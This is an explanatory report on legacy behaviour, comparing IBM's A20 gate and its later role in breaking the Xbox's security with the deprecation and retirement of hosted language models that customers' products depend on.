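# The A20 gate and the removal of unsafe legacy behaviour from AI systems

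## What legacy behaviour is and why products come to depend on it

Legacy behaviour is something a system still does because users or older software rely on it, though its makers would not choose it today. Much of it is harmless, but some is unsafe because it gives attackers a way in or harms the people who use the system. Removing unsafe behaviour can still break other people's products, so someone has to judge how much disruption the removal will cause and whether it is justified, and it may be unclear who should decide. Makers of personal computers faced this problem over the A20 gate, a switch IBM added to its PC/AT in 1984 so that programs relying on a quirk of an older processor would keep working. Companies that sell access to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face it whenever they change or withdraw a model that customers have built on.

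Microsoft Excel contains an everyday example. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, and the count includes 29 February 1900, which never existed. The mistake came from Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet program, and Microsoft copied it so that users could move worksheets between the two. Microsoft has not corrected it. *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, a Microsoft support note, explains that a correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, change the results of formulas that work out the day of the week, and break the exchange of dates with other programs. Leaving the error in place means only that Excel gives the wrong weekday for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people enter.

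The worksheets, the formulas and the other programs are all dependent products. A dependent product is any program, service or established use that stops working, or works worse, when a behaviour changes. This includes people's habits as well as code, which matters more for chatbots than for spreadsheets.

### Hyrum's law

Microsoft never promised Excel's customers that the nonexistent date 29 February 1900 would work, but their worksheets came to rely on it. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, drew a general rule from experiences of this kind. He had spent five years improving the company's core C++ libraries, and found that even the simplest change could cause failures in some distant system. His rule concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of requests that one program can make of another. Wright wrote that, given enough users, the promises in an API's contract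 do not matter: "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". His colleague Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law, and Google's book on software engineering describes it as a dominant factor in any discussion of changing software over time.

The dependence usually builds up unnoticed. For instance, an API may come with no guarantee of speed, but if it has always been fast, customers will build products that fail when it slows down.

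The book's example is the hash table, a common way to store items so that a program can look them up quickly. When a program lists the items, their order depends on the table's internal workings, and the table's makers never promised to preserve it. Programmers wrote code that relied on the order anyway. Attackers then began sending inputs chosen to overload hash tables, which gave programming language designers a security reason to make the order unpredictable. Some languages now shuffle it on every run, partly to stop programmers from relying on it. According to Google's engineers, some code now uses the shuffling as an inefficient source of random numbers, so removing the shuffling would break that code too.

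Hyrum's law is one engineer's observation from a very large company, and it is not quantitative. The "somebody" who depends on a behaviour could be a hobbyist or a hospital. The law is a good reason to expect some breakage from any removal, but it doesn't help judge whether the breakage is tolerable. To judge that, Google's engineers recommend weighing the value of each change against the work of finding and repairing whatever it breaks.

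### Deprecation and retirement

Makers usually withdraw a feature or model in two stages. Deprecation is the announcement, made while it still works, that it will be withdrawn. Retirement is the date from which it no longer works or is no longer offered.

Announcing a deprecation achieves little on its own. In a chapter on withdrawing old systems, Google distinguishes advisory deprecation, which has no deadline, from compulsory deprecation, which has one. Warnings without a deadline slightly reduce new uses of the old system and rarely lead existing users to leave. A deadline works only if the team in charge has the authority to break the products of users who ignored it. But if the last remaining user is a system the whole company depends on, the team behind that system has something close to a veto.

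Some users depend on an old system without knowing it. To find them, Google's teams switch the system off for short planned outages, make the outages longer as the deadline approaches, and see what fails. This works because Google mostly withdraws internal systems and can trace who uses them. IBM could not trace its customers' use in this way. The history site OS/2 Museum describes the number of home-made programs that relied on the older processor's quirk as "unknown and unknowable". Providers of language models fall between Google and IBM, since they can count each customer's requests but cannot see what the customer's software does with the replies.

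### How a product depends on a language model

In most products that use a commercial language model, the model runs on its provider's computers. The product sends a request through an API, giving the name of the model, some instructions and the text to work on, and the provider's servers send back a reply.

Customers never have a copy of a hosted model, which is the main difference from older software. A developer who relies on an ordinary software library can keep an old version for as long as it runs. Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires* that every request to a hosted model fails from the shutdown date, and that the provider alone sets the notice period. Kim studied open-source projects on GitHub that had moved away from retired models. In 94% of these migrations, developers had to edit the source code because they had written the model's name directly into it instead of into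 a settings file, which would have made the change simpler.

Changing the name is often easy, but developers also adjust the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request, until one particular model does what they want. The same wording may not suit another model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects earlier findings of this, including one that the best prompt templates do not transfer even between models of the same family.

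More recent studies found milder effects. In an experiment in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers optimised a prompt for one model and tested it on another, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% across the pairs of models, and the transferred prompt changed only about one answer in ten. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 such transfers, tested on 559 chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 transfers, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised the accuracy of a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 14.49% to 17.59%.

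Reusing one model's prompt on another is therefore risky, though in these tests it usually did no serious harm. Both experiments measure whether the prompt helps the new model. A developer who has to switch models cares more about whether the product still behaves as it did before, and the experiments provide only slight evidence about that.

In many products, code reads the model's replies and no person sees them, so the product also comes to depend on the format of those replies. A shop's software might ask a model to turn a customer's e-mail into JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, and then copy the fields into a database. If a newer model puts a friendly sentence before the data, the copying fails, although a human reader would see nothing wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes this kind of failure after model updates. As a partial fix, it recommends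 a mode, offered by some providers, that forces replies into a fixed structure. This mode protects only the format, so the content of the replies can still change.

Providers can also change a model while keeping the same API. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes updates to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its replies), its safety policies and the servers that run it. Customers may then see lower accuracy, malformed output, or refusals of requests that used to succeed. The paper classes these effects as unintended drift. That label seems too simple for the refusals, since the provider may have intended them. A customer whose legitimate requests have stopped working cannot easily tell whether the cause is a safety fix or a fault.

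Developers can protect themselves from some changes to a hosted model by requesting a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version. A snapshot prevents most surprises but also keeps the model's old faults. Developers can instead request a name that moves to newer versions, which brings in safety improvements automatically, along with every other change. For example, `gemini-flash-latest` leads to the newest release of one type of Gemini model, and Google gives two weeks' notice by e-mail before it changes the version behind the name.

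OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect differences between snapshots, and recommends that they use fixed versions and regularly test their own applications. OpenAI also tries to keep the API itself stable, but it counts a change in the order of the fields in a JSON reply as harmless, even though, under Hyrum's law, somebody's code depends on that order.

Model names can also be misleading. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using the snapshot `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` asked whether plain `gpt-5-mini` would remain available after the snapshot's shutdown. OpenAI has scheduled both for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

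A snapshot lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it will retire its Claude Opus 4.5 model on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. That exception lets OpenAI withdraw a dangerous model quickly. IBM and Microsoft had no comparable power over programs that customers already had on floppy disks.

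### Three ways an old behaviour survives

Makers sometimes add a component to a newer system solely to reproduce an older system's behaviour for whatever depends on it. This is called a compatibility shim, after the thin piece of wood or metal used in carpentry and engineering to make two parts fit.

Microsoft's *Understanding Shims* explains how this works in Windows. When a new version of Windows changes a function, an old program may fail. Changing the function back could break other programs and would undo the improvement, so Windows redirects only the failing program and leaves the others using the new function. Every program has a table listing the addresses of the Windows functions it uses. When the failing program loads, Windows replaces an address in that table with the address of a shim, which can then alter the request, handle it, or send it elsewhere.

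These shims run with no more privileges than the program they serve, so Microsoft argues that they open no additional security hole. They can even prevent one when an old program refuses to start without administrator rights it never needs, because a shim can make that check succeed without the user granting those rights. This is probably about as safe as legacy behaviour gets, since the shim affects only one program. The A20 gate was also a shim, but it acted on the memory of the whole machine.

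Language models have a looser equivalent in translators, which let software written for one provider's API use another provider's models. A translator can reproduce the first API's format, though often imperfectly, but it cannot reproduce the first model's habits. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) reports on 1,115 test cases in which seven translators converted model replies. The meaning changed in 391 of them, or 35%, and 278 of those changes were avoidable. The faults also seem to persist across releases. In each of 50 consecutive releases of LiteLLM, one such translator, at least 31 of 51 main types of request changed meaning when converted to OpenAI's format.

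An old behaviour can also survive because the old version stays available. OpenAI's April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 is due to stay available until 14 January 2027. In some cases, developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. The best-known example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI began trying to retire in 2025. Keeping a version available spares its users a migration, but it preserves anything unsafe in the model along with what they valued.

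The hardest cases to notice are defaults that people inherit without deciding to keep them. A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. Programmers carry defaults from one project to the next, and the more existing code uses an old system, the more new code tends to follow it. Google's engineers describe owners who move on to a new system and hope the old one will fade away, though some critical project still uses it. In their experience it seldom does. A model's name can persist in source code in the same way, because nobody has had a reason to look at that line since it was written. There may be no one who can explain why an inherited default is still there, and no one responsible for removing it.

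### Four questions for each case

This report compares cases as different as a memory switch and a chatbot by asking the same four questions about each: who depended on the behaviour, what it exposed, whether its makers could separate it from the rest of the system, and how it ended.

Almost every Excel worksheet with a date in it depends on the extra day that Excel wrongly includes in 1900. The error gives users the wrong weekdays for January and February of that year. Microsoft could remove it only by shifting nearly every later date, so in practice it can't be separated from the rest of the date system. The error is still in Excel, and Microsoft can tolerate it because it does so little harm. A security hole that was as widely relied on and as hard to separate would be a far more serious problem.

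No published study appears to compare the A20 gate with AI systems, so this report must argue the comparison from documented cases, of which the gate has the longest record.

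## Why the A20 gate was built and how dependence on it grew

The IBM PC of 1981 used Intel's 8088 processor, a cheaper version of the 8086 that handles memory addresses in the same way. Both work with 16-bit numbers, and a 16-bit number can tell apart only 65,536 bytes of memory, or 64K. Intel wanted the processors to reach a full megabyte. A program therefore gives each address as two 16-bit numbers, a segment and an offset, and the processor combines them:

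address = segment × 16 + offset

Programmers write these addresses in hexadecimal, or base 16, where multiplying by 16 puts a zero on the end of a number. In the address F800:8000, the segment is F800 and the offset is 8000. Multiplying the segment by 16 gives F8000, and adding the offset gives 100000. In decimal that is 1,048,576, or one megabyte. In binary it is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so it needs 21 bits.

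The 8086 sends each bit of an address to memory along a separate line, and it has only 20 lines, numbered A0 to A19. Addresses of one megabyte or more need a 21st bit, which the processor drops. When a program asks for the first byte past one megabyte, memory receives only the lower 20 bits, which are all zeros, and returns the byte at address 0, an effect called address wrap-around. A program can address at most 65,520 bytes past one megabyte, so wrapped addresses always fall in the lowest 64K of memory.

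Intel's 80286, which followed in 1982, has 24 address lines and can reach 16 megabytes. It starts in real mode, which imitates the 8086 so that old programs will run. An operating system can then switch it to protected mode, which gives access to the rest of the memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. The imitation of the 8086 is inexact because the 80286 keeps the 21st bit in real mode, so F800:8000 reaches the first byte above one megabyte instead of wrapping around to zero. Intel knew about the difference and advised designers to add circuitry that forced the extra lines to zero if any program relied on wrap-around. IBM chose the 80286 for the PC/AT, and some programs did rely on wrap-around.

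### Who relied on wrap-around

Programmers around 1980 understood wrap-around well and used it deliberately, but by the 1990s many experts thought these programs relied on it by accident. In his 1994 reference book *Undocumented PC*, Frank van Gilluwe blamed bugs in a few very old programs and saw no reason to use wrap-around on purpose. Michal Necasek, who writes the OS/2 Museum site, quotes the passage in *The A20-Gate Fallout* and shows that it is wrong.

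One use was to save time and space. A program that sets its segment to F800 can reach the top 32K of the megabyte with small offsets and the bottom 32K with large ones. The top held the BIOS, the permanent software that starts the machine, and the bottom held data the system was using. Sotomayor (2016), recalling the period on a mailing list, explains that programmers did this to avoid reloading the processor's segment register, which holds the segment number.

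A more elaborate use came from CP/M, an operating system for earlier microcomputers. To use a system service, such as reading a file, a CP/M program called memory location 5. That location held a jump instruction, and the two bytes starting at location 6 held the jump's destination. CP/M sat directly above the memory available to the program, so the program could also read the destination to find out how much memory it had.

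In 1980 Tim Paterson wrote 86-DOS, the forerunner of IBM's and Microsoft's DOS, and kept this CALL 5 entry point so that people could easily translate CP/M programs for the 8086. He did not want to place the system directly above each program, because that would have split the 8086's larger memory into pieces. His way round this is set out in OS/2 Museum's *Who needs the address wraparound, anyway?*. The two bytes at location 6 had to hold the program's memory size, normally FEF0, or 65,264 bytes. The processor would also treat them as the offset of the call. Paterson wanted the call to arrive at address C0, near the bottom of memory, where he had put a jump into DOS. But FEF0 is already far larger than C0, and adding a segment only makes the sum larger still. The call could reach C0 only by going over the top of memory and wrapping. He chose the segment F01D:

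F01D0 + FEF0 = 1000C0

The 8086 drops the leading 1, which leaves C0.

Paterson's manual offered CALL 5 to help translate existing programs and did not recommend it for new ones. This was what Google calls an advisory deprecation, and it predated the IBM PC. CALL 5 still worked three decades later in a preview version of Windows 8.

Microsoft Pascal was harder to deal with. IBM sold it as IBM Pascal from 1981, among the first software for the PC. It was a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a program the computer can run. It added the same start-up code to every program it produced, so all of those programs depended on whatever that code relied on. Microsoft used it to build commercial products, including its assembler.

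The start-up code copied a program's fixed data to the top of a 64K segment, starting at offset 65,534 and working down. The trouble came when DOS had loaded the program low in memory. Suppose the last two bytes of the data are at address 40,958. The offset alone is too large by 24,576, so the segment has to be negative: −24,576 divided by 16 is −1,536. A 16-bit register stores −1,536 as 64,000, and the processor calculates

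64,000 × 16 + 65,534 = 1,089,534

Dropping the 21st bit subtracts 1,048,576 from the address and leaves 40,958, as intended. An 80286 would keep the bit and read from the wrong location, above one megabyte.

Microsoft supplied the source code of this start-up routine with the compiler, and OS/2 Museum found comments in it that the segment "may be negative". Slightly more complicated code could have avoided negative segments during the copying. On a PC with less than 64K of total memory, avoiding them would have been much harder, because the data segment itself had to start below address zero.

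Necasek considers this code odd but not buggy. It worked on every PC that existed when Microsoft wrote it, and Intel had not yet released the processor on which it would fail. IBM's customers would have cared little about the distinction, because they would still have seen an old program stop working on an expensive new computer.

### Evidence from Microsoft's patent

The best evidence that these two cases mattered is a patent application that Microsoft filed on 10 April 1985, about eight months after IBM announced the PC/AT. *Method and operating system for executing programs in a multi-mode microprocessor* states that programs written in Microsoft Pascal and programs using CALL 5 "will fail on the standard 80286 system". OS/2 Museum's *MS OS/2 Patents* identifies the inventor, Gordon Letwin, as Microsoft's chief architect of OS/2, the operating system that Microsoft and IBM later developed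 to succeed DOS.

The patent does not give IBM's reasons. IBM had also chosen the gate well before Letwin wrote, since some BIOS source files that mention it are dated November 1983. But Microsoft supplied both DOS and the Pascal compiler, and the problem was still recent, so IBM probably had the same programs in mind.

An older story blamed the A20 gate on WordStar, a popular word processor that began on CP/M. OS/2 Museum reports that Necasek ran version 3.24 under a debugger set to stop the program whenever it used CALL 5, and the program never stopped. He found no use of CALL 5 in version 3.20 either. Nobody has properly examined version 3.02, but it did not run on PC DOS 1.1 or later, so IBM had no reason to keep it working in 1983.

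WordStar read the memory size stored at location 6. On systems where DOS put C0 (192 bytes) there, version 3.24 behaved as though the computer had almost no memory. The story was therefore close to the truth, since WordStar depended on the number that Paterson had built into CALL 5, though not on the call itself or the wrap-around.

### Why a software fix was not enough

IBM had a commercial reason to keep old programs working. Letwin writes that customers usually hesitate to buy a computer with a new processor if it cannot run the programs they own, while publishers wait for sales before they write new ones. The 80286's real mode was meant to solve this problem by running old programs, so each one that failed would give customers less reason to buy a PC/AT.

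No published record shows which alternatives IBM considered. In The A20-Gate Fallout, Necasek works through the ones that were technically possible.

CALL 5 was the easier of the two problems. A new version of DOS could have placed a one-byte interrupt instruction at location 5, which would have passed control to DOS without wrap-around and left the memory size at location 6 intact. Letwin wrote that on computers with memory above one megabyte, an instruction placed in that memory could instead forward the call to DOS. Later versions of DOS did this by copying the five-byte jump at C0 to 1000C0, so the call worked whether or not the address wrapped.

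The Pascal programs had no single entry point to repair. Their start-up code used wrap-around to reach ordinary data, and DOS would have had to recognise and patch that code in each program. By 1984 Microsoft and IBM had released several variants of the code and had given customers the source to modify. Nobody knew how many customers had changed it, or how. A patch that searched for known instructions would have missed the altered versions, as well as programs from any other compiler that used the same trick.

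DOS could instead have loaded the programs above the first 64K. The segments would then never have been negative, and the PC/AT had room, since even the smallest model came with 256K. But if DOS had done this only for Pascal programs, it would still have had to recognise them. If it had done so for every program, users of the smallest model could have loaded programs into only about three quarters of its memory, although DOS might still have allocated the rest for other purposes. Necasek calls this solution bulletproof but probably unpalatable.

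All of these fixes also required a new version of DOS, which many customers would not have been running. People commonly started their computers from a floppy disk, and some publishers sold programs on disks that included their own copy of DOS. A customer who started a PC/AT from such a disk would be running DOS 1 or 2, without any of the fixes.

A change to the computer itself would apply to every program. It would cover all of these cases, including programs IBM had never heard of, but it would also affect programs that did not need it.

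### How the gate works

The A20 gate sits on the line that carries the 21st address bit, called A20 because the numbering starts at zero. The gate is a logical AND, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its inputs are the bit from the processor and a control signal. When the control signal is 1, the gate is open and the bit passes through unchanged. When the signal is 0, the gate is closed and memory always receives a zero for that bit, so the address 1000C0 becomes 0000C0, just as on an 8086.

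A closed gate restores wrap-around at the top of the first megabyte by holding address bit 20 at zero. This also makes the whole second megabyte repeat the first, the fourth repeat the third, and so on. A PC/AT with two megabytes of memory can therefore use only one of them until a program opens the gate.

IBM used a spare output pin on the keyboard controller, a small chip that handles communication with the keyboard, to supply the control signal. Sotomayor, who refers to the PC/AT's designers as "we", recalls that they discovered the problem late in development, when they could still add wires to the circuit board but no more logic. This is one person's memory more than thirty years later, but it fits the result, since few designers starting from scratch would choose a keyboard chip to control memory.

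When the computer started, the BIOS opened the gate to count and test the memory, then closed it before handing control to DOS. DOS and its programs ignored it. Two BIOS functions also opened the gate, one to copy data to and from memory above a megabyte and the other to enter protected mode. IBM provided no function for controlling the gate alone. It probably saw no need for one, because it expected protected-mode systems such as its own version of XENIX to replace DOS within a few years.

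### New programs that needed the gate closed

For several years the gate caused very little trouble. Old programs kept working, but new programs with the same fault also worked, so their programmers had no sign that anything was wrong.

The most important of these came from EXEPACK, a tool that Microsoft released in early 1985 with its C compiler. EXEPACK shrank program files to save disk space, mainly by replacing runs of identical bytes with a short code. According to a 1986 e-mail, it reduced one communications program from 80K to 33K. Each packed file contained a small unpacker, which restored the program in memory when the user started it. Like the Pascal start-up code, the unpacker worked downwards from near the top of a 64K segment, and it used negative segments if DOS had loaded the program low enough.

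Reuben Borman, who wrote EXEPACK, told OS/2 Museum that this time the reliance on wrap-around was unintentional. It was also unnecessary, since the unpacker would have worked equally well without letting the segment fall below zero. But packed programs ran correctly on a PC/AT with the gate closed, so the fault went unnoticed until the late 1980s. Microsoft fixed the version built into its linker, the tool that assembles finished programs, in the first half of 1988, but never fixed the stand-alone EXEPACK tool.

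IBM had designed the gate by late 1983, more than a year before EXEPACK appeared, so EXEPACK cannot have been a reason for building it. IBM built the gate for programs from 1981 to 1983, but by the 1990s it mostly served programs written later, and packed programs were the most common source of trouble with it.

Microsoft Word added to the problem on a smaller scale. OS/2 Museum reports that the spell checker in Word 2 and 3 for DOS, sold from about 1985 to 1987, used CALL 5 the whole time it was running. Microsoft had licensed the spell checker from Software Heaven, and its copyright notices go back to 1981. Necasek thinks it highly probable that nobody at Microsoft realised for years that Word depended on the gate.

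He and others had searched for years for a widely used program that relied on CALL 5 before this one turned up. There may have been more. A reader of OS/2 Museum pointed out that Novell's 1991 update to its network software fixed CALL 5 for programs brought over from CP/M. Novell did not name the programs, but presumably some customer had complained.

### Programs that needed the gate open

The gate became a burden around 1987, when a growing number of programs needed it open while others still needed it closed. Some of the new demand came from DOS extenders, products from companies such as Phar Lap and Rational that let a DOS program use memory beyond the first megabyte.

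Dependence on the gate also grew because of the high memory area, the 65,520 bytes just above one megabyte. On an 80286 with the gate open, a program in real mode can reach these bytes directly, because their addresses no longer wrap. DOS users were short of memory, so this made the 80286's imperfect imitation of the 8086 useful. But older programs used the same addresses to reach the bottom of memory, so each address had to lead to one of two places, depending on which program was running.

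Software therefore had to keep opening and closing the gate, and IBM had provided no standard way to do it. Hewlett-Packard and AT&T had devised controls that were incompatible with IBM's. Manufacturers also disagreed on what a closed gate should do. The PC/AT forced the 21st address bit to zero everywhere, while Compaq's 386 computers made only the second megabyte repeat the first.

Microsoft responded with HIMEM.SYS, a driver that managed the high memory area and operated the gate for other programs. According to OS/2 Museum, some versions contained at least a dozen handlers for different computers, and manufacturers could install their own if none of these worked. Around 1990 the manufacturers realised that incompatible controls were hurting their sales and stopped inventing new ones. After that, most computers offered both IBM's original method and a faster one from its later PS/2 range.

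Switching the gate through the keyboard controller was slow and could interfere with the keyboard. OS/2 ran DOS programs alongside its own by moving constantly between real and protected mode, and it changed the gate each time. The programmer Jeff Parsons explained in a December 1987 e-mail, which he published in PCjs' *Somebody Put a SPELL On Me* (2018), that this was causing OS/2 to lose and duplicate keystrokes. The fault appeared only with keyboards from other makers and with an automated testing tool.

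Parsons had written a small program that stopped OS/2 from touching the gate and left it open permanently. He warned that this would break programs relying on wrap-around, but the only one he had come across was Word's spell checker. This is weaker evidence than it seems that dependence was already rare by 1987, because OS/2 probably filled so much low memory that packed programs never loaded where their fault would show.

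Their fault showed in 1991, with version 5 of DOS. Users could now move much of DOS into the high memory area, which required an open gate and left more room at the bottom of memory. Programs therefore loaded lower than before, and many packed ones stopped with the message "Packed file is corrupt", although the files were undamaged. They stopped partly by luck, because the unpacker checked for a marker at the start of each block of data and usually failed to find one when it read from the wrong place. Without that check, users might have run programs that were damaged in ways much harder to diagnose.

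By then there were too many packed programs to replace. Microsoft researcher Peter Ferrie writes in *the original appcompat solving a 20 year old mystery for me* that asking customers to update their software "was not an option". Instead, DOS checked each program as it loaded, and when it recognised the faulty unpacker it replaced the instructions in memory before the program ran. Microsoft's patent on the technique, *Method for revising a program to obtain compatibility with a computer configuration*, also covers programs built with Rational's DOS extender, which failed in low memory too.

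Patching of this kind would have been unreliable for Pascal programs in 1984. It was more practical for EXEPACK because the unpacker existed in only five or six variants, all from Microsoft, which had not invited customers to edit it.

Microsoft's fix was incomplete. DOS applied the patches only when it had loaded itself into high memory, on the assumption that the gate would otherwise be closed. Sometimes the gate was open anyway, and EDIT, the text editor supplied with DOS 5, could then fail with the same message because it ran on a copy of QBASIC that still contained the old unpacker.

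Microsoft blamed the unpacker in its support articles and did not mention the gate. One article, preserved in the KnowledgeBase Archive, told users to keep starting extra copies of the DOS command interpreter until the program ran. Each copy took up memory, and once the copies had filled the first 64K, the program had to load above it. This was a manual version of the remedy Letwin had described in 1985.

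The gate also caused problems for processor makers. Intel's 486 contained a cache, a small store inside the chip for recently used data. When the processor found data in the cache, it sent no request to memory, so a gate outside the chip had no effect. A program reading address 100000 could receive data cached under that address when it should have received the data at address 0. Intel therefore added a pin, called A20M#, to control whether the processor ignored the 21st bit when it searched the cache. Later processors needed the same mechanism.

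Cyrix could not rely on such a pin because it sold processors as upgrades for older 386 computers whose boards had no connection for one. Its remaining options were unattractive. One was to never cache the first 64K of each of the first two megabytes, which gave up some of the speed customers were paying for.

Memory managers such as Microsoft's EMM386 had to keep the real gate open and imitate a closed one for programs that expected one. EMM386 intercepted each attempt to change the gate, through either the keyboard controller or the faster PS/2 method, and changed the processor's memory tables to match. This let software reproduce wrap-around without a physical gate, but it relied on 386 features that the PC/AT's processor lacked.

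### Was IBM right to build it?

When Necasek traced the Pascal code, he concluded in OS/2 Museum that the gate was "the only safe choice". In The A20-Gate Fallout, however, he argues that IBM should have left the address line alone and forced software to adapt, and that this would have saved developers and users a great deal of time and money over the following decades.

These verdicts are compatible because they rest on different information. In 1983 IBM knew that some commercial programs would fail and that it could not find all the others that would. It had no reason to expect DOS extenders or the high memory area, and it thought DOS would soon be gone. Necasek accepts that the gate looked like the lesser evil at the time. He regrets what came afterwards, including that the gate later became a security weakness, most famously in Microsoft's Xbox.

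The gate was the only safe choice if "safe" means that no existing program breaks, but IBM could have decided to break some. Nobody knows how many would have failed or how quickly their publishers would have repaired them. Necasek's view in hindsight is plausible, given how many companies ended up doing extra work for a small set of programs. But his figure of "many millions of dollars" for the cost of keeping the gate is an impression rather than a calculation, and the evidence doesn't show how much leaving it out would have saved.

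The choice also became harder to reverse. In 1984 IBM could have refused on its own to support wrap-around, at the risk of losing some sales. By 1987 EXEPACK had spread the dependence further, and many companies were making compatible computers. Hardware and software makers each had to support the other's existing products, and Necasek argues that no single company could end the dependence any longer.

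Much of the later trouble came from how IBM introduced the gate, and IBM could have avoided some of it without breaking old programs. A BIOS function for opening and closing the gate would have given other manufacturers a standard to follow, and might have spared Microsoft from writing most of the dozen handlers in HIMEM.SYS. IBM could also have asked developers to test new programs with the gate open. Borman's unpacker would have failed such a test whenever DOS loaded a program low enough, and the fix was small.

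A request alone might have achieved little. Paterson's manual had discouraged new uses of CALL 5 since 1980, yet Microsoft later sold a spell checker that used it. IBM would have needed to make new programs fail visibly while their authors could still fix them, but it had little incentive to do so because it expected to replace DOS.

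## The security cost of the A20 gate and its withdrawal

Microsoft had little time to develop its first games console, the Xbox, which went on sale in late 2001, and used ordinary PC parts. These included a Pentium III-generation Intel processor and a chipset (the chips that link a processor to memory and other devices) that nVidia also sold for PCs in a slightly different form. The parts had features that PCs had accumulated since the 1980s, including the A20 gate. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) describes how the Xbox Linux Project, which wanted to run Linux on the console, used the gate to get past Microsoft's security. Steil calls the project "we", so this is a participant's account.

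No Xbox game needed wrap-around. The games were new programs, written for a simplified version of Windows 2000, which descended from Windows NT. In the manual for its K5 processor, AMD gives Windows NT as an example of an operating system that never closes the gate. Microsoft also intended the console to reject any software the company had not approved, including DOS programs from 1981.

### How the gate defeated the Xbox's security

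Microsoft sold the console below cost and made its money on games, so it wanted to keep out copied games, unlicensed programs and Linux. It used a chain of checks in which each piece of software verified the next before running it. The chain began with 512 bytes of code in a hidden read-only memory (ROM) inside one of the chipset's chips, where owners could not replace it. This code checked a small loader, the loader checked the Windows kernel, and the kernel checked the game. The loader and the kernel were in flash memory, which an owner could rewrite or replace, so the chain relied on the processor starting in the hidden ROM.

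Processors of this family start executing code 16 bytes below the top of their address space, and on the Xbox the hidden ROM occupied the top 512 bytes. The 21st bit of an address that close to the top is always 1. Closing the gate forced that bit to 0, so the processor started one megabyte lower, in ordinary flash memory, and ran whatever the owner had put there instead of the code in the hidden ROM.

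The Xbox Linux Project used this against the second version of the console. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, had already obtained the secrets of the first version by building a device to read data as it passed between the chips. Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished chips and made new ones with a revised ROM and a new key. The project extracted the new ROM's contents within days of getting the revised consoles. Its members kept the method secret until 2005, when the Xbox 360 was replacing the console, and Steil believed that Microsoft still did not know how they had done it.

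The gate was one of many weaknesses in the Xbox. Huang had read the first ROM without using it, and the revised ROM had other faults, including a method of verifying the loader that a standard cryptography textbook warned against. Without the gate, the project would probably have taken longer but still succeeded. However, Huang had needed a university hardware laboratory, and the gate let people with much less equipment break the console's security.

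Only someone who had opened the Xbox could use the A20 gate to get past its security. On an ordinary PC this would hardly count as a weakness, because the owner can already run any program and gains nothing by opening the case and forcing the gate closed. But the Xbox was designed to restrict its owner, so the gate, which had been harmless in this respect for 17 years, became a security hole without anyone changing it.

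The Xbox's A20 gate came with its processor, and nobody appears to have chosen to include it. Steil thinks Microsoft never fully analysed what the processor could do, and he advises designers to be "very careful with components that have legacy functionality". Removing the gate would have required a custom processor, which he says would have cost a lot more. A cheaper remedy might have been to alter the chipset, which Microsoft was already customising, so that the lower starting address mapped to nothing. The gate would then have been useless to an attacker even though it was still there.

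### An old behaviour that AMD had dropped

Steil's paper describes another legacy behaviour, at the opposite end of memory. If the hidden ROM found that the loader was wrong, it had to halt the processor and switch itself off so that nobody could read it. A halted processor could not switch off the ROM, but if the ROM was switched off first, the processor would carry on into flash memory. Microsoft's engineers therefore put the instruction that switched off the ROM at the last address, expecting the processor to run off the end of the address space, raise an error and stop.

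The Intel processor in the Xbox continued from address zero instead of stopping as an AMD processor would have, and a hacker known as visor used this to take control of the console's startup.

Intel's processors started near the top of memory, but in the 1970s some computer makers wanted their ROM at the bottom. Intel therefore let the processor pass over empty addresses without an error, reach the top and continue from zero. AMD employees told the Xbox Linux team that AMD had left this behaviour out of its own designs because nobody needed it any more, AMD considered it a security risk, and removing it would not cause significant incompatibility. This is AMD's account of its own decision, as reported by Steil, but he mentions no product that stopped working as a result.

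Microsoft's mistake came from changing suppliers. The first Xbox development systems used AMD processors, but Intel then offered its chips for less, and Microsoft apparently did not retest the security code on the new hardware. The code worked only on a processor that lacked the old behaviour, so in effect it depended on AMD's safety improvement. Hyrum's law also applies here, because people come to rely on fixes as readily as on faults. A customer who switches from a supplier that has removed an unsafe behaviour to one that has kept it may get the behaviour back without noticing.

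Microsoft revised the ROM before anyone had found this flaw, so the second version of the console also had it. By then Microsoft had already thrown away one batch of chips, and it decided that another revision would be too expensive.

### The update program that Microsoft could not block

The third case involves Microsoft's own software. When an owner switched on an Xbox without a game in it, the console ran a menu program called the dashboard. The dashboard verified nearly all of its data files before using them, but it did not verify its fonts, and the code that handled fonts had a fault. An owner could use altered fonts to make the console run unapproved software every time it started.

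Microsoft corrected the dashboard and distributed the new version on new consoles and through its online service, Xbox Live, but owners put the old version back. Microsoft then changed the kernel in newer consoles so that it would not run the old dashboard, and hobbyists turned to a second Microsoft program with the same fault. Microsoft blocked that one too. A third program with the fault was an update program that added Xbox Live features to early consoles, and Microsoft had put it on the disc of every game that used the service. Those games ran it each time they started, so they would have stopped working if the kernel had blocked it.

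Steil writes that "we won", and criticises Microsoft for dealing with programs one at a time instead of searching for every copy of the fault after the first attack. A search would still have led Microsoft to the update program, but perhaps while fewer discs carried it. Microsoft might also have found a narrower rule, such as refusing the program only when it started from the hard disk, as the attack required. It is hard to tell from Steil's account whether that was practical.

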